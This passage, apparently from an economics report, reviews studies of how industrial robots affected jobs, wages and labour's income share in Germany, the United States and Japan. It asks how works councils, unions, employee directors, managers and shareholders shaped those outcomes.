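In their first draft, from 2017, Dauth and colleagues wrote that each robot destroyed two manufacturing jobs, and that this added up to about 275,000 jobs, or almost 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment. People still repeat both claims. The 2018 slides gave nearly the same numbers, but the published version lowers the loss to 1.7 jobs per robot and gives no national total.

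Leaving out the national total was sensible because a comparison between counties, like the Japanese comparison between industries, cannot give one by itself. According to the 2018 slides, estimating the total also requires an economic model.

The other claim was that robots had helped to lower labour's share of income. The draft based this on its finding that robots raised output per worker but not wages. The slides repeated the claim, but the published study contains no estimate of the labour share. The claim fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which automation always lowers labour's share, and it may well be true, but it is not an established finding about Germany. A good estimate would be valuable, because a governance regime could protect jobs while letting most of the gains go to shareholders.

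The draft also suggested that unions and works councils had accepted lower wages in exchange for job security. In the published version, workers who stayed at the same plant did comparatively well, while those who had to move suffered the large losses. This weakens the case that workers accepted lower wages to keep their jobs.

### Areas with strong unions

In the table above, manufacturing lost almost three times as many jobs per robot where unions were weak as where they were strong. Plants in strongly unionised areas kept twice as many additional incumbent workers. Young entrants also lost less there, the opposite of what we would expect if unions had simply protected their members at the expense of outsiders.

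These differences could easily be due to chance, because the two totals are about 0.5 percentage points apart and the uncertainty around each is large enough to account for the gap. Union membership is also a proxy for several things, including powerful works councils and tougher wage bargaining, and strongly unionised areas may differ in other ways that affect jobs. The pattern held when the economists compared counties within the same federal state, but they do not claim that unions caused it.

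County data also assign robots to counties according to their mix of industries, so a worker in an "exposed" county may work in a plant that never bought a robot. To measure the effect of codetermination, researchers need to know which workplaces bought robots and which had works councils.

### What a works council can do

The *Works Constitution Act* (2001) gives works councils their powers. Employees may elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees who can vote. Three eligible voters, or a union with members there, can call the meeting that starts the election process. Councils are separate from the employee directors who sit on the boards of larger companies.

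The law does not require employees to form a works council, and many never do. In 2015, 41% of German workers had one at their workplace, according to *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025). Coverage ranged from 9% of workers in plants with 5 to 50 employees to 89% in plants with more than 500.

| What the employer wants to do | What the employer must do first | What the council can do |
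|---|---|---|
| Dismiss someone | Consult the council and give reasons | Object on certain grounds, for example that the person could do another job after retraining |
| Hire, transfer or regrade someone (companies with more than 20 voters) | Get the council's consent | Refuse on certain grounds, after which the employer can go to court |
| Install new machinery | Give the council the plans and discuss the effects on employees | Make suggestions and objections |
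| Install technology that monitors employees | Reach agreement with the council | Withhold agreement, which sends the dispute to conciliation |
| Change jobs so much that people's skills no longer suffice | Agree on training with the council | Take a disagreement to conciliation |

Conciliation is handled by a committee with equal numbers from each side and an independent chair. In the last two rows of the table, the committee's decision binds the employer.

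Under the Act, an employer who has consulted the works council can give a worker notice even if the council objects. A dismissal without consultation is void. If the council objects and the worker sues, the employer must normally keep the worker in the job, if they ask, until the case is over. The council's power over dismissals is therefore weaker than many descriptions imply, including that of Findeisen and colleagues, who call it a veto that only a labour court can overrule.

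A works council cannot stop a company from buying a welding robot, but it can make the purchase more expensive by insisting on training, contesting dismissals and refusing to let managers move people into lower-paid grades. It also has a say over overtime and shift times, so managers who want its cooperation on those matters have a reason to consider its views on robots. The Works Constitution Act gives councils the task of safeguarding employment and promoting the employment of older workers, and it now extends some of their rights to AI.

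### Comparing workers in similar plants

Findeisen and colleagues used an annual survey of about 15,000 German workplaces, which asked about robots in 2019. They identified plants that first adopted robots between 2015 and 2018 and linked them to employees' social security records, so the researchers could follow workers who left.

The study paired each production worker in a robot-adopting plant with a similar worker in a plant that had never used robots. The two workers had to match in sex, nationality, full-time or part-time status, broad occupation and industry, and be close in pay, experience and plant size. Most importantly, either both plants had a works council or neither did. The final sample had 17,721 workers in 718 plants. All the workers were aged 25 to 60 and had been at their plant for at least two years before the robots arrived.

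The economists then measured how much more likely workers were to stay if their plant adopted robots, separately for plants with and without councils. They subtracted one result from the other to remove any tendency of council plants to keep their staff longer with or without robots.

After three years, about 12% of the production workers had left their original plant. In plants with councils, workers were around 4 percentage points more likely to stay if the plant had adopted robots. In plants without councils, robots had no clear effect on whether workers stayed.

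The study found no difference in total employment between robot-adopting plants with works councils and those without. Plants without councils did not shed large numbers of existing workers when they bought robots, but their staff did become slightly less likely to have a job anywhere, by about 1 percentage point after three years. Workers in plants with councils saw no such decline. These findings differ somewhat from the usual account that robots often bring job cuts and works councils prevent them. ZEW, the Mannheim research institute that published the study, introduced it with that account in a press release, *Technologisation*.

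The automation studied was small in scale. The average new adopter had three or four robots in 2018, whereas plants that already had robots in 2014 averaged 44. The results may therefore not apply to a company that automates a whole department at once.

### Older workers and vulnerable workers

Councils helped younger and older workers about equally to stay at their plant, but staying mattered more for older workers. Workers under 55 who left generally found other jobs, while those aged 55 to 60 often did not. In plants without councils, robots reduced the older group's chance of being employed by around 3 percentage points. Councils raised older workers' employment by about 2 points, a large effect given that only about 2.5% of the group were out of work three years after robots arrived.

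Robots had no clear effect on production workers' pay overall, with or without a works council. In routine manual jobs, which robots are most likely to take over, wages fell in plants without councils and held steady in plants with them, leaving wages about 3.5% higher where there was a council. Councils cannot negotiate general wage rates, but managers need their consent to move a worker into a different pay grade. Blocking downgrades is one way a council could keep wages from falling.

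The wage figures cover only people who stayed at their plant, but they do not fit the 2017 draft's suggestion that workers accept lower pay in return for security, since routine workers in council plants had more of both. Those gains may have come at the expense of non-production workers. In a shorter version of the study for the journal *EconPol Forum*, Findeisen and colleagues report that councils limited the earnings gains of non-production workers when robots arrived, which kept inequality within plants from rising.

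### When labour is scarce

A company that struggles to recruit has reason to keep its staff. Findeisen and colleagues tested whether difficulty recruiting makes a works council unnecessary. For each plant, they compared local vacancies with local job seekers in each occupation and weighted the results by the plant's mix of jobs. They then separated the quarter of plants that could most easily find replacements from the rest.

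Councils increased retention only in the plants where replacements were easy to find. When the economists instead split the plants in half, the effect was smaller but still visible in the half where replacements were easier to find, which is consistent with it fading gradually as labour becomes scarcer.

This is probably the most useful result in the study for comparing countries. Germany and Japan both have ageing populations, and a shortage of workers can produce the same behaviour as a strong works council. If a German or Japanese company retrains its staff during a labour shortage, that does not show that its governance made the difference, because an American company with the same shortage might do the same. Testing the effect of governance requires cases where there are many applicants for each job, such as a recession or an occupation where a new technology has reduced demand for workers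 everywhere at once.

### Training, better robots and productivity

Works councils might protect workers by making companies retrain them. Among plants that adopted robots, the share of staff who received training before adoption was about 5 percentage points higher in plants with councils than in similar plants without them. The gap grew to 14.5 points around the time of adoption, then fell back to 7. The increase included both low-skilled and high-skilled workers. Workers may also have been keener to train, because learning to run one plant's equipment is more worthwhile for people who expect to stay there.

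Plants with councils had just as many robots per worker, but the share of robots that work behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher. These robots are usually larger and more productive than the cheaper kind that works alongside people. The gap in value added per worker between plants with and without councils also widened, from around 12% before adoption to 30% afterwards.

Findeisen and colleagues connect these results to so-so automation, because firms that bear more of the cost of displacement should gain more productivity from the machines they do buy. The findings fit this prediction, but each comparison has only about 170 to 270 observations, some of them from the same plant in different years. The economists describe the results as patterns, not causal effects. The productivity and training gaps before adoption are so uncertain that it is hard to tell how much either grew.

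The theory also predicts that companies with councils will reject some robots that other companies would buy. The economists found no clear difference in adoption and concluded that councils do not hinder it, but their estimate is very imprecise. Only 1.6% of the surveyed plants newly adopted robots. The estimated effect of a council was a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 1.2-point reduction to a 0.4-point increase, so councils could deter adoption substantially or encourage it modestly. If councils have no effect on adoption, the higher productivity probably comes from training and cooperation after the purchase rather than from rejecting poor robots.

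### Who forms a council, and who gets hired

Employees decide whether to have a council, which makes its effects hard to isolate. Plants with councils tend to be larger, more productive and better paying. The matching accounts for much of these differences, and workers in the two groups of plants had similar career paths before the plants installed robots. But plants with councils may buy robots in different circumstances, for instance when they are expanding, while other plants buy them to cut costs. Workers at plants with councils would then be more likely to stay even if the council had no effect.

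Findeisen and colleagues checked for this by controlling for plant size and for investment in computer systems and in buildings, which often accompanies expansion. The effect on retention remained, but when they controlled for investment, it emerged more slowly and was estimated less precisely. They could not check whether managers who get on well with a council would have retrained people anyway. They also did not match plants on whether a union wage agreement covered them, so unions could account for some of the apparent effect of councils. They quote a 2022 survey of the research, which concluded that the effects of works councils were still an open question because the research lacked anything resembling an experiment.

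Despite these gaps, the study is stronger evidence about governance than comparisons between countries. But it was designed to cover only workers who had been at the plant for at least two years, so it cannot follow people the plant never hired.

In a supplementary result, plants with councils made about seven fewer hires in half a year around the time of robot adoption than comparable plants without councils. The average adopter made 14. In the years before and after, the gap was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Total employment was the same in both kinds of plant, so councils appear to have changed who held the jobs but not how many jobs there were.

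The hiring figures are hard to reconcile with the county estimates, in which entrants lost less where unions were strong. The hiring figures deserve more weight because they come from the plants that bought robots, while the county estimates are very imprecise. But the hiring figures do not show how old the people who missed out were, or whether they found work elsewhere. A works council represents a plant's current employees, and by doing so may have slightly reduced job seekers' chances of being hired there.

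## The United States: industrial robots, compared with Germany and Japan

Areas of the United States with more industrial robots lost jobs and wages relative to other areas. In Germany the total number of jobs hardly changed, and in Japan cheaper robots were associated with more jobs. Most of the gap between the American and German results comes from shops, building firms and other services that used hardly any robots. The ranking is therefore weak evidence for a theory of corporate governance, though such a theory might predict it because American companies answer mainly to shareholders and can dismiss workers cheaply. Better evidence about worker organisation comes from within the United States, where cities with strong unions adjusted to automation differently from cities with weak ones.

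### American commuting zones from 1990 to 2007

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 commuting zones covering the mainland United States. They ended their main analysis in 2007 to exclude the financial crisis. Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about 120,000 robots, or roughly one per 1,000 workers.

As in the German study, the two economists estimated each zone's robot exposure from its mix of industries. They combined the mix in 1970, before robots spread, with the number of robots each of 19 industries had added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, so their purchases should reflect better technology rather than events in American industry. The economists left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its purchases might be a poor guide to American ones.

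This design is meant to filter out robot purchases with specifically American causes, such as worsening labour relations, an example Acemoglu and Restrepo give. If American managers bought robots to escape a hostile union, those purchases are excluded. The study therefore estimates how robots affected workers under American rules, but not whether those rules led firms to buy more robots.

Relative to other zones, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of a zone's population in private-sector jobs by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and hourly wages by 0.77%. The losses fell mainly on machinists, assemblers, welders and other manual workers, but no education group clearly gained, not even people with a master's degree or doctorate.

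The national loss should be smaller than the local one, because robots in Detroit make cars cheaper and raise shareholders' incomes everywhere. Using an economic model that allows for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the national employment share by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in all. They advise more caution about these figures than about the local ones, because the model assumes, for example, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%.

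Many people still quote the older range from Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 draft, which put the effect at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points of employment and 0.25% to 0.5% of wages. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) attributes that range to the 2020 article, though it sensibly warns against applying the American figures to other countries or to humanoid robots.

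The result holds up in several checks. The zones most exposed to robots after 1990 had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990. The effect remains when the car industry or Detroit is left out, and investment in computers or other machinery is not linked to similar harm. The size of the effect depends on the years studied, though.

| Period | Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers on the share of people in work | Effect on hourly wages |
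|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 (main estimate) | −0.39 points | −0.77% |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 points | −1.13% |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 points | −1.19% |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 points | −1.60% |

Over the longer periods, job losses are smaller and wage losses are larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages kept falling in the affected areas and that some of the lost jobs then came back. If so, counting only jobs understates the long-run harm.

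Figures for robots in each American industry begin only in 2004, so the economists scaled up three years of data to cover the whole period. As in the German study, a shock that hit the same industries in several countries at once could distort the result. The economists looked for such shocks, including Chinese imports and offshoring, and found none that explained the result.

### Most of the difference is outside the factories

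Manufacturing accounts for a little over a third of the employment decline in the American study. If the same proportion applies to the six jobs lost per robot, about two of them were in manufacturing, compared with 1.7 in Germany. Each robot therefore seems to have displaced a similar number of factory workers in the two countries.

The other four American jobs were lost in construction, shops and personal services, whereas each German robot was associated with about two extra jobs outside manufacturing. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the American service losses to lower local spending by people who lose their jobs or take pay cuts, which leaves local businesses needing fewer staff.

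This suggests that job protection could matter indirectly. German factories kept most of their existing workers and hired fewer young people, many of whom found work in services instead. Local spending may have held up better as a result. Neither study tested this, and exports are a competing explanation. Germany's gains in service jobs came almost entirely from counties that used robots to make cars, many of them for foreign buyers. American carmakers, by contrast, were losing customers even at home.

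Germany also exported more than six times as much robotics-related equipment per worker as the United States, and Japan made nearly all its own robots. Some of the work of designing and making robots therefore stayed in those countries.

Weak evidence suggests that the German pattern is common in western Europe. *Automation and Jobs* (Mammadov, 2026) charts employment in seven western European countries, including Britain, and shows that jobs outside manufacturing grew as robots spread. Codetermination cannot explain the growth in Britain, which does not require it. The evidence is weak because service employment would probably have grown in these countries without robots.

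Unlike the German research, *Robots and Jobs* estimates what happened to labour's share of income. Between 1992 and 2007, American industries that added one more robot per 1,000 workers produced more, but the share of their income going to workers fell by about 0.8 percentage points. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat this simple comparison of 19 industries as mainly descriptive, but it fits their theory that automation shifts income from workers to owners.

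### Differences in method and period

| | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 | 1978–2017 |
| How economists isolated the effect of robots | Robot purchases in five European countries | Robot purchases in seven European countries | Falling robot prices |
| Main regional measure | Share of the population in work | Number of jobs | Number of jobs |
| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers | −0.39 points, or about −1% | No clear change | +1.9% |

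Much of the contrast with Japan comes from the choice of measure. One more robot per 1,000 workers went with 1.9% more employment in Japanese areas and about 1.6% less in American ones, a gap of 3.5 points. But the population of the Japanese areas grew almost as fast as employment, so the share of people in work barely changed there, while in the United States it fell by about 1%. Measured by that share, the gap is only about one point.

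The two methods may also capture different kinds of automation. When robots become cheaper, a factory that already uses them saves money without displacing more workers. It can then cut its prices, sell more and hire. The American measure is meant to capture robots taking over new tasks, which displaces workers. A study based on robot prices is therefore more likely to find job gains, whatever the country's institutions.

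The size of the contrast with Germany depends on the years studied. Most of the German manufacturing losses appeared after 2007, when the main American estimate ends. If both studies stopped in 2007, the German losses would look much smaller than they do in the published result. If both ran to 2014, the estimated American job losses would shrink by more than a third.

*Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022) notes that several American studies find that robots harm jobs and wages, while results for other economies are less clear. Institutions could explain that pattern, but so could differences in trade, years studied or method. Comparing the same industry in all three countries at least removes differences in what their factories make.

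### Robots in car factories

*Automation, digitalization, and changes in occupational structures in the automobile industry* (Krzywdzinski, 2021) traces car making in Germany, Japan and the United States from the early 1990s to 2018. The 2020 working-paper version draws on robot counts, each country's occupational statistics and 439 trade-press articles. Of those, 393 came from one German magazine, so the account of German factories is the most detailed.

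Germany had nearly five times as many robots per worker as the United States across the whole economy, but the two countries were close within the car industry. In 2018, the German car industry had 390 robots per 1,000 blue-collar workers and the American industry had 320, assuming factories ran two shifts. Japan's had about 360 in 2015. Much of the national gap therefore comes from the larger share of Germans who make cars, and has little to do with how a typical company decides whether to automate.

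By the 1990s, machines did 90% to 100% of the main work in carmakers' body shops in all three countries, where robots weld the car's shell. Companies disagreed about automating final assembly, where workers fit seats, cables and trim to many different models. Japanese companies had tried to automate it and then pulled back. In one of the two assembly shops at Toyota's Takaoka plant, people do all the assembly work. Driverless carriers replace the assembly line in that shop, and the company can expand or shrink the shop's capacity as orders change. American companies also reduced automation in assembly during the 1990s.

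German companies kept trying to automate assembly. Volkswagen automated about a third of assembly at Wolfsburg in 1997, and in 2019 it opened electric-car production at Zwickau with an automation level of 30%. Daimler used 45 robots to assemble rear axles and halved the number of workers on that job.

These strategies do not follow the division between liberal and coordinated economies. Companies in coordinated Japan and the liberal United States both chose to leave assembly largely to people, while companies in coordinated Germany tried hardest to automate it. Toyota's choice had more to do with flexibility than with protecting jobs. Jürgens, in *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, traces this approach to the 1950s, when Toyota made cars in small and unpredictable numbers. The company fitted old machines with automatic shut-off switches so that workers could leave them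 and do something else.

Robot counts are also a poor measure of automation. Krzywdzinski found that the number of robots per car worker roughly tripled after the 1990s, although the share of work done by machines hardly changed. Carmakers bought many of the extra robots because cars now combined steel with aluminium and plastic, which had to be joined, and because safety rules required more precise work. Much automation involves no robots. Jürgens describes an engine plant that Ford opened in Cleveland in 1951, where one supervisor and two maintenance workers ran a production line almost 400 metres long. The machines on that line would not count as robots, because each could do only one job.

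This criticism also applies to Acemoglu and Restrepo's study, though less strongly. They adjusted for each industry's growth and divided new robots by the number of workers in 1990, so an industry that shed workers without adding robots would not look more automated. But they could not distinguish a robot that replaced a welder from one that glued a new kind of panel.

### Jobs in car factories

| Car industry | United States | Germany | Japan |
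|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, early 1990s | 10,000–30,000 | 10,000–30,000 | About 90,000, on a broader definition |
| Robots, 2018 | 128,000 | 108,000 | About 100,000 |
| Employees, 2018 | Almost 1,000,000 | 880,000 | 916,000 |
| Blue-collar share, late 1990s | About 80% | About 70% | Just over 70% |
| Blue-collar share, latest year | About 80% (2018) | 60% (2018) | 67% (2015) |
| Engineers and technicians, early 2000s | 6–7% | 12% | 6–7% |
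| Engineers and technicians, latest year | 6–7% (2018) | 18% (2018) | 11% (2015) |

Germany's car industry had several times as many robots in 2018 as in the early 1990s, yet its blue-collar workforce stayed at around 500,000. In Japan, the number of robots fell by more than a quarter after 2008, while employment recovered from the financial crisis and passed 900,000.

American car employment halved, from over 1.3 million in 2000 to 660,000 in the crisis, before recovering to almost a million. Falling sales had much more to do with the losses than robots did, although comparing only the robot and job figures for 2000 to 2009 could suggest otherwise. The three big Detroit companies' share of the American market fell from about 75% in the mid-1990s to below 50%, and then demand collapsed, pushing General Motors and Chrysler into insolvency.

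Robots may still have eliminated jobs in the car industry. Carmakers might have employed even more people without them, and body shops had already shed most of their manual welders before the study period. Krzywdzinski says that a descriptive comparison cannot identify causes. His comparison is also compatible with the American commuting-zone result, which does not depend on the car industry and in which most of the job losses were outside factories. The car industry does show that robot numbers alone are a poor predictor of employment.

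The kinds of jobs changed more in Germany and Japan than in the United States. The number of engineers and technicians roughly doubled in both countries. American companies kept almost the same mix of occupations. Assembly workers rose from 43% of American production workers in 2007 to 51% in 2018. The United States had about 41,000 welders in 1999 and 45,000 in 2018.

In Japan the number of welders fell from 24,200 in 1995 to 14,200 in 2015, or about 2.6% a year. Retirements and transfers could account for most of a decline that slow. Japanese companies could therefore have cut welding jobs by two-fifths without breaking a promise of lifetime employment, although the statistics do not record how the welders left.

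The growth of German engineering jobs fits Hall and Thelen's account of employers who built a strategy of high-quality production around strong labour rights. Krzywdzinski also mentions research attributing American carmakers' weakness at reorganising production to a lack of trust between managers and workers. But American companies had moved much of their passenger-car design abroad, which removes engineers from the American figures, and German suppliers had moved much of their assembly work to eastern Europe, which raises engineers' share of the jobs left in Germany. Japan had moved less production abroad and still changed in the same direction as Germany, so relocation is probably not the whole explanation.

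### American unions and new workers

American law does not give employees works councils, but union strength varies widely from city to city. *Technological Change and Unions* (Huetsch, 2024) uses this variation to study routine manual jobs, which are easier to automate because they consist of physical tasks with well-defined steps. The study covers up to 200 metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2019 and controls for each area's industries, the age and education of its workers, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure of robot exposure.

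Huetsch argues that unions make layoffs expensive. A firm that expects to automate therefore has a reason to stop hiring years in advance, so that it has fewer workers to lay off later. If this is right, strong unions should protect older workers, reduce openings for younger ones, and make total employment fall sooner.

The data fit all three predictions. Huetsch compared an area at the 90th percentile of union membership with one at the 10th, a difference of 29 percentage points. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of routine manual jobs in total employment fell by 2.5 points more in the highly unionised area than in the less unionised one. The average decline was about 6 points. By 2019 the less unionised areas had almost caught up.

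Young workers bore more of the early decline. In the highly unionised area, the proportion of routine manual workers who were under 30 fell by an extra 4 percentage points in the 1980s, about 11% of its starting level. Their wages fell by about 9 points relative to those of workers over 50, though this difference had disappeared by 2010. The effect of the missing hires was still visible in 2010, when the gap was largest around the age of 50, among people who would have started work in about 1980.

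In Huetsch's economic model, strong unions reduce the losses from automation for workers already in these jobs by up to 4% of lifetime consumption, but increase them for people who enter later by up to 2%. The entrants lose less than existing workers gain because they can choose another occupation, although doing so pushes down wages there.

The finding resembles the evidence from German plants with works councils, but not the less precise figures for German counties. The burden can evidently shift to entrants without employee directors, works councils or a custom of lifetime employment, and it may be enough that some workers are expensive to dismiss.

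But American unions also bargain over pay, and high wages give firms another reason to automate. In Huetsch's model, workers' power to raise wages results from high layoff costs, so the model does not separate the effect of wages from that of layoff costs.

A more serious problem is that Huetsch measured union membership between 1995 and 2005, well after the changes began. A city whose factories stopped hiring in the 1980s would have had an older workforce by then, and older workers may be more likely to belong to a union. In that case, the lack of hiring could partly explain its high membership. Huetsch found similar results with membership data from as early as 1986, but that is still six years too late to rule this out.

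Robots may also weaken unions. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025), which covers 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018, found that union membership rates fell in regions more exposed to robots, because employment shifted between industries. This complicates any comparison of countries that treats union strength as fixed when estimating how it changes the effect of robots. A country could have weak unions because it automated heavily, and a regression might then make weak unions look like the cause of job losses that came before them.

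### Ageing and the demand for robots

The strongest alternative to an institutional explanation of robot use is that Germany and Japan ran short of factory workers earlier than the United States. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) argue that ageing creates a shortage of middle-aged people, who do much of the manual work in factories, and that firms respond by developing and buying robots. They estimate that ageing alone accounts for close to half of the variation between countries in robot adoption. MIT News, reporting on the same research, put the figure at 35%.

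The pattern also appears inside the United States, where metropolitan areas that are ageing faster invest more in robots. These areas share the same company law and much the same dismissal law, so ageing very probably affects robot investment independently of those laws.

Ageing leaves between half and two-thirds of the variation unexplained, depending on which figure is right. This remainder can't be attributed to institutions alone, because it also reflects differences in industry, wages, exports and government subsidies, as well as errors in counting robots. Some of the effect of institutions may also be attributed to ageing, because Germany and Japan have both old populations and institutions that protect workers.

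Ageing might also help to explain why robots did more harm in the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that fast-ageing countries developed robots to deal with labour shortages, then exported them to countries that were ageing more slowly, including the United States. A robot that fills a vacancy in Stuttgart may displace a worker in Ohio, where staff are easier to find. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the gap in job losses. It does complicate any simple comparison of regimes, because Findeisen and colleagues found that German works councils made a difference only where workers were easy to replace. If the same is true elsewhere, councils might have mattered more in the United States than in Germany.

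## Who controls the firm: employee directors, managers and owners

Works councils and unions give workers power in the workplace, while corporate governance in the narrow sense concerns who sits on the board, who manages the firm and who owns its shares. Economists have studied changes in each of these within a single country, which holds national law and culture constant. They found that business-trained managers lower pay and that powerful shareholders lower both pay and hiring, while a minority of employee directors has little measurable effect on either. Much less of this evidence concerns machines, so it is a better guide to who gets a firm's income than to which firms automate.

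### Employee directors in Germany

Until 1994, nearly every German stock corporation had to give employees a third of the seats on its supervisory board, however few people it employed. The government wanted to end this rule for companies with up to 500 employees, but the opposition, which controlled the upper chamber of parliament, wanted to keep it. Under their compromise, companies founded from 10 August 1994 onwards have no employee directors unless they grow past 500 employees, while older companies must keep theirs and cannot avoid this by reincorporating. As a result, two similar companies founded a few months apart have had different boards ever since.

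*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the cut-off with those founded in the two years after. To check whether older companies differed for some other reason, it also compared private limited companies of the same ages, whose rules did not change. Founders do not seem to have delayed incorporation to keep employees off the board, and older and younger companies survived at similar rates. The law clearly changed who sat on boards. Among listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held about 30% of the seats in older companies and 3% in younger ones.

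| Outcome | Companies with employee directors, compared with those without | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for comparable workers | 0.4% to 2.3% higher | Could be zero; a gain above 4% is unlikely |
| Labour's share of value added | About 3 points lower | Could be zero |
| Fixed assets per worker | 56% to 80% higher | Probably above zero, but the size is very uncertain |
| Value added per worker | 2% to 8% higher | Could be zero |
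| Employment in Germany | 5% to 7% higher | Could be a large rise or a large fall |
| Share of staff leaving each year | 0.1 to 0.9 points lower, from 9.5% | Could be zero |

The pay result is the most certain. Jäger and colleagues also found no sign that employee directors reduced investment, and companies with them seem to have invested more. This is more surprising than the pay result, because economists had long argued that owners would invest less if workers could claim part of the return.

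It is unclear whether the extra capital replaced any workers, partly because fixed assets include buildings and patents as well as machines. In a 2019 draft, Jäger and colleagues considered whether owners had bought labour-saving equipment to get around their employee directors, and rejected the idea because employment was, if anything, higher. But their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of a fifth. Employee directors may push for investment in existing plants because it makes jobs there more secure. Managers may also prefer spending money on the company to paying it out as dividends, and employee directors may support them. The results do show that employee directors need not obstruct capital spending, which includes spending on automation.

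The 2019 draft also reported that companies with employee directors outsourced less. The share of their sales value produced in-house was 16 percentage points higher, compared with a base of 43%. The final version uses a smaller sample better suited to studying wages, in which the effect is closer to zero and could be due to chance. The claim that employee directors prevent outsourcing therefore has weak support.

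### Voice without control

Employee directors did not raise pay, and Jäger and colleagues suggest this is because they had a say on the board but did not control it. Shareholders' representatives always keep a majority, the supervisory board does not set wages itself, and employee directors have a legal duty to the company rather than to the staff who elected them. Employee directors can get information and argue for a different plan, and most boards decide unanimously, but shareholders do not have to give way on anything that matters to them.

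An older German law, passed in 1951, gave employees more power by granting them half the board seats in large coal and steel companies. Jäger and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Jan Svejnar, which found that the law raised average wages in those industries by 6%. That study relied on industry averages, so it is much cruder evidence, but it fits the idea that workers gain more when shareholders cannot outvote them.

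Board seats may also matter less than rights over particular decisions. Works councils, which have such rights, helped workers stay at plants that bought robots. Employee directors had no clear effect on how long staff stayed, although Jäger and colleagues did not look separately at firms that were automating. Works councils and employee directors may still reinforce each other, since employee directors usually sit on the council too. The estimated effect of employee directors on pay was slightly larger in industries where councils are common.

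The 1994 reform mostly affected small companies. Fewer than 7% of the younger stock corporations ever reached 500 employees. Employees have far stronger representation in German companies with more than 2,000 employees, where they elect half the board, although the chair, usually a shareholders' representative, breaks ties. The AI plans of these larger companies attract the most attention, but the reform provides little evidence about such companies.

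### Business-trained managers in the United States and Denmark

Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, studied firms that appointed a chief executive with a business degree. Within five years, wages fell by 6% in the United States and 3% in Denmark, relative to firms whose managers had no such degree. Labour's share of income fell by 5 percentage points in the United States and 3 in Denmark. The two groups of firms had been on similar paths before the appointments, and afterwards output, investment and employment grew no faster at the firms with business-educated chief executives.

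A board that already plans to hold down pay might hire a business graduate to do it, so Acemoglu and colleagues also studied appointments that followed a manager's retirement or death. In a second test, they used the spread of the appointment of business graduates among firms of similar size in the same region and industry. For Denmark, they used the influence of role models on students' choice of degree to separate the effect of business education from the kind of person who chooses it. In the 2022 version of the study, they concluded that the practices and values people acquire in business education caused the fall in wages.

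Their explanation is that business-trained managers share fewer rents with workers, meaning that they pass on less of the firm's profit as pay above what is needed to keep staff. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose workers receive 65% of a firm's income. If wages fall by 6% and nothing else changes, labour's share falls by 3.9 points, which is most of the 5-point fall observed in the United States. For Denmark, a 3% fall in wages gives about 2 of the 3 points. Lower pay can therefore account for most of the change even if machines replaced no workers. Investment also did not speed up, which suggests that these managers did not automate on a large scale.

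The result fits poorly with the view that national regimes determine how firms treat workers. Denmark is a coordinated economy, yet business-trained managers there changed pay in the same direction as American ones. The Danish effect is about half the size, which could mean that Danish institutions limit managers. It could equally reflect differences in the firms or managers studied, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate these explanations.

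### Large shareholders in the United States

Most shares in American public companies belong to institutional investors, such as pension funds and asset managers. Their holdings have become more concentrated. *Shareholder Power and Workers' Labor Market Outcomes* (Kim, 2025) reports that the average combined stake of institutions that each own at least 5% of a company rose fourfold between 1980 and 2023, to over 20%.

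In *Shareholder Power and the Decline of Labor*, Falato, Kim and von Wachter (2022) linked the ownership of public companies to census records of their workplaces from 1982 to 2015, about 7.3 million annual observations. When the combined stake of a company's five largest institutional shareholders rose by 10 percentage points, its workplaces employed 2.3% fewer people and their payrolls were 2.5% lower.

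Large investors may buy into companies that are already shrinking. To check this, the economists compared companies in which large institutional stakes had grown by at least 5 percentage points with companies where institutions had bought just as many shares, but spread across smaller holders. Employment had followed similar paths in the two groups before these purchases. Five years later, workplaces with more concentrated ownership had about 2.4% fewer employees and 2.6% lower payrolls than the others.

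The total number of jobs lost may be small. When Falato and colleagues gave more weight to larger workplaces, the effect on employment growth mostly disappeared, while the effect on pay remained. Large shareholders seem to have reduced both jobs and pay at small workplaces but mainly pay at larger ones.

The kind of investor mattered a great deal.

| Type of institution | How it invests | Change in employment when its share of institutional holdings rises by 10 points |
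|---|---|---|
| Index-like | Holds many companies for a long time | Higher |
| Short-term | Trades often, holds many companies | No clear change |
| Dedicated | Holds large stakes in few companies for a long time | −0.6% |
| Activist | Campaigns publicly for changes at companies | −6.7% |

Short-term investors had no clear effect on employment in these figures, while dedicated investors, whose long horizons make them a form of patient capital, were associated with slightly fewer jobs. This counts against the common belief that impatient investors are the main threat to jobs. Dedicated and activist investors both have a strong reason to influence management. The result for dedicated investors also fits the earlier worked example, in which a patient owner had more reason than an impatient one to replace a worker.

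Activist shareholders may own far less than a third of a company, yet they seem to affect jobs more than employee directors do with a third of the board seats. Employee directors cannot appeal to a majority that shares their interests, but an activist can win over other shareholders, who also want higher returns, and together they can replace the managers. In 2012, the investor Bill Ackman won a shareholder vote at the railway Canadian Pacific and installed a new chief executive, who decided to cut about 4,500 jobs, or 23% of the workforce.

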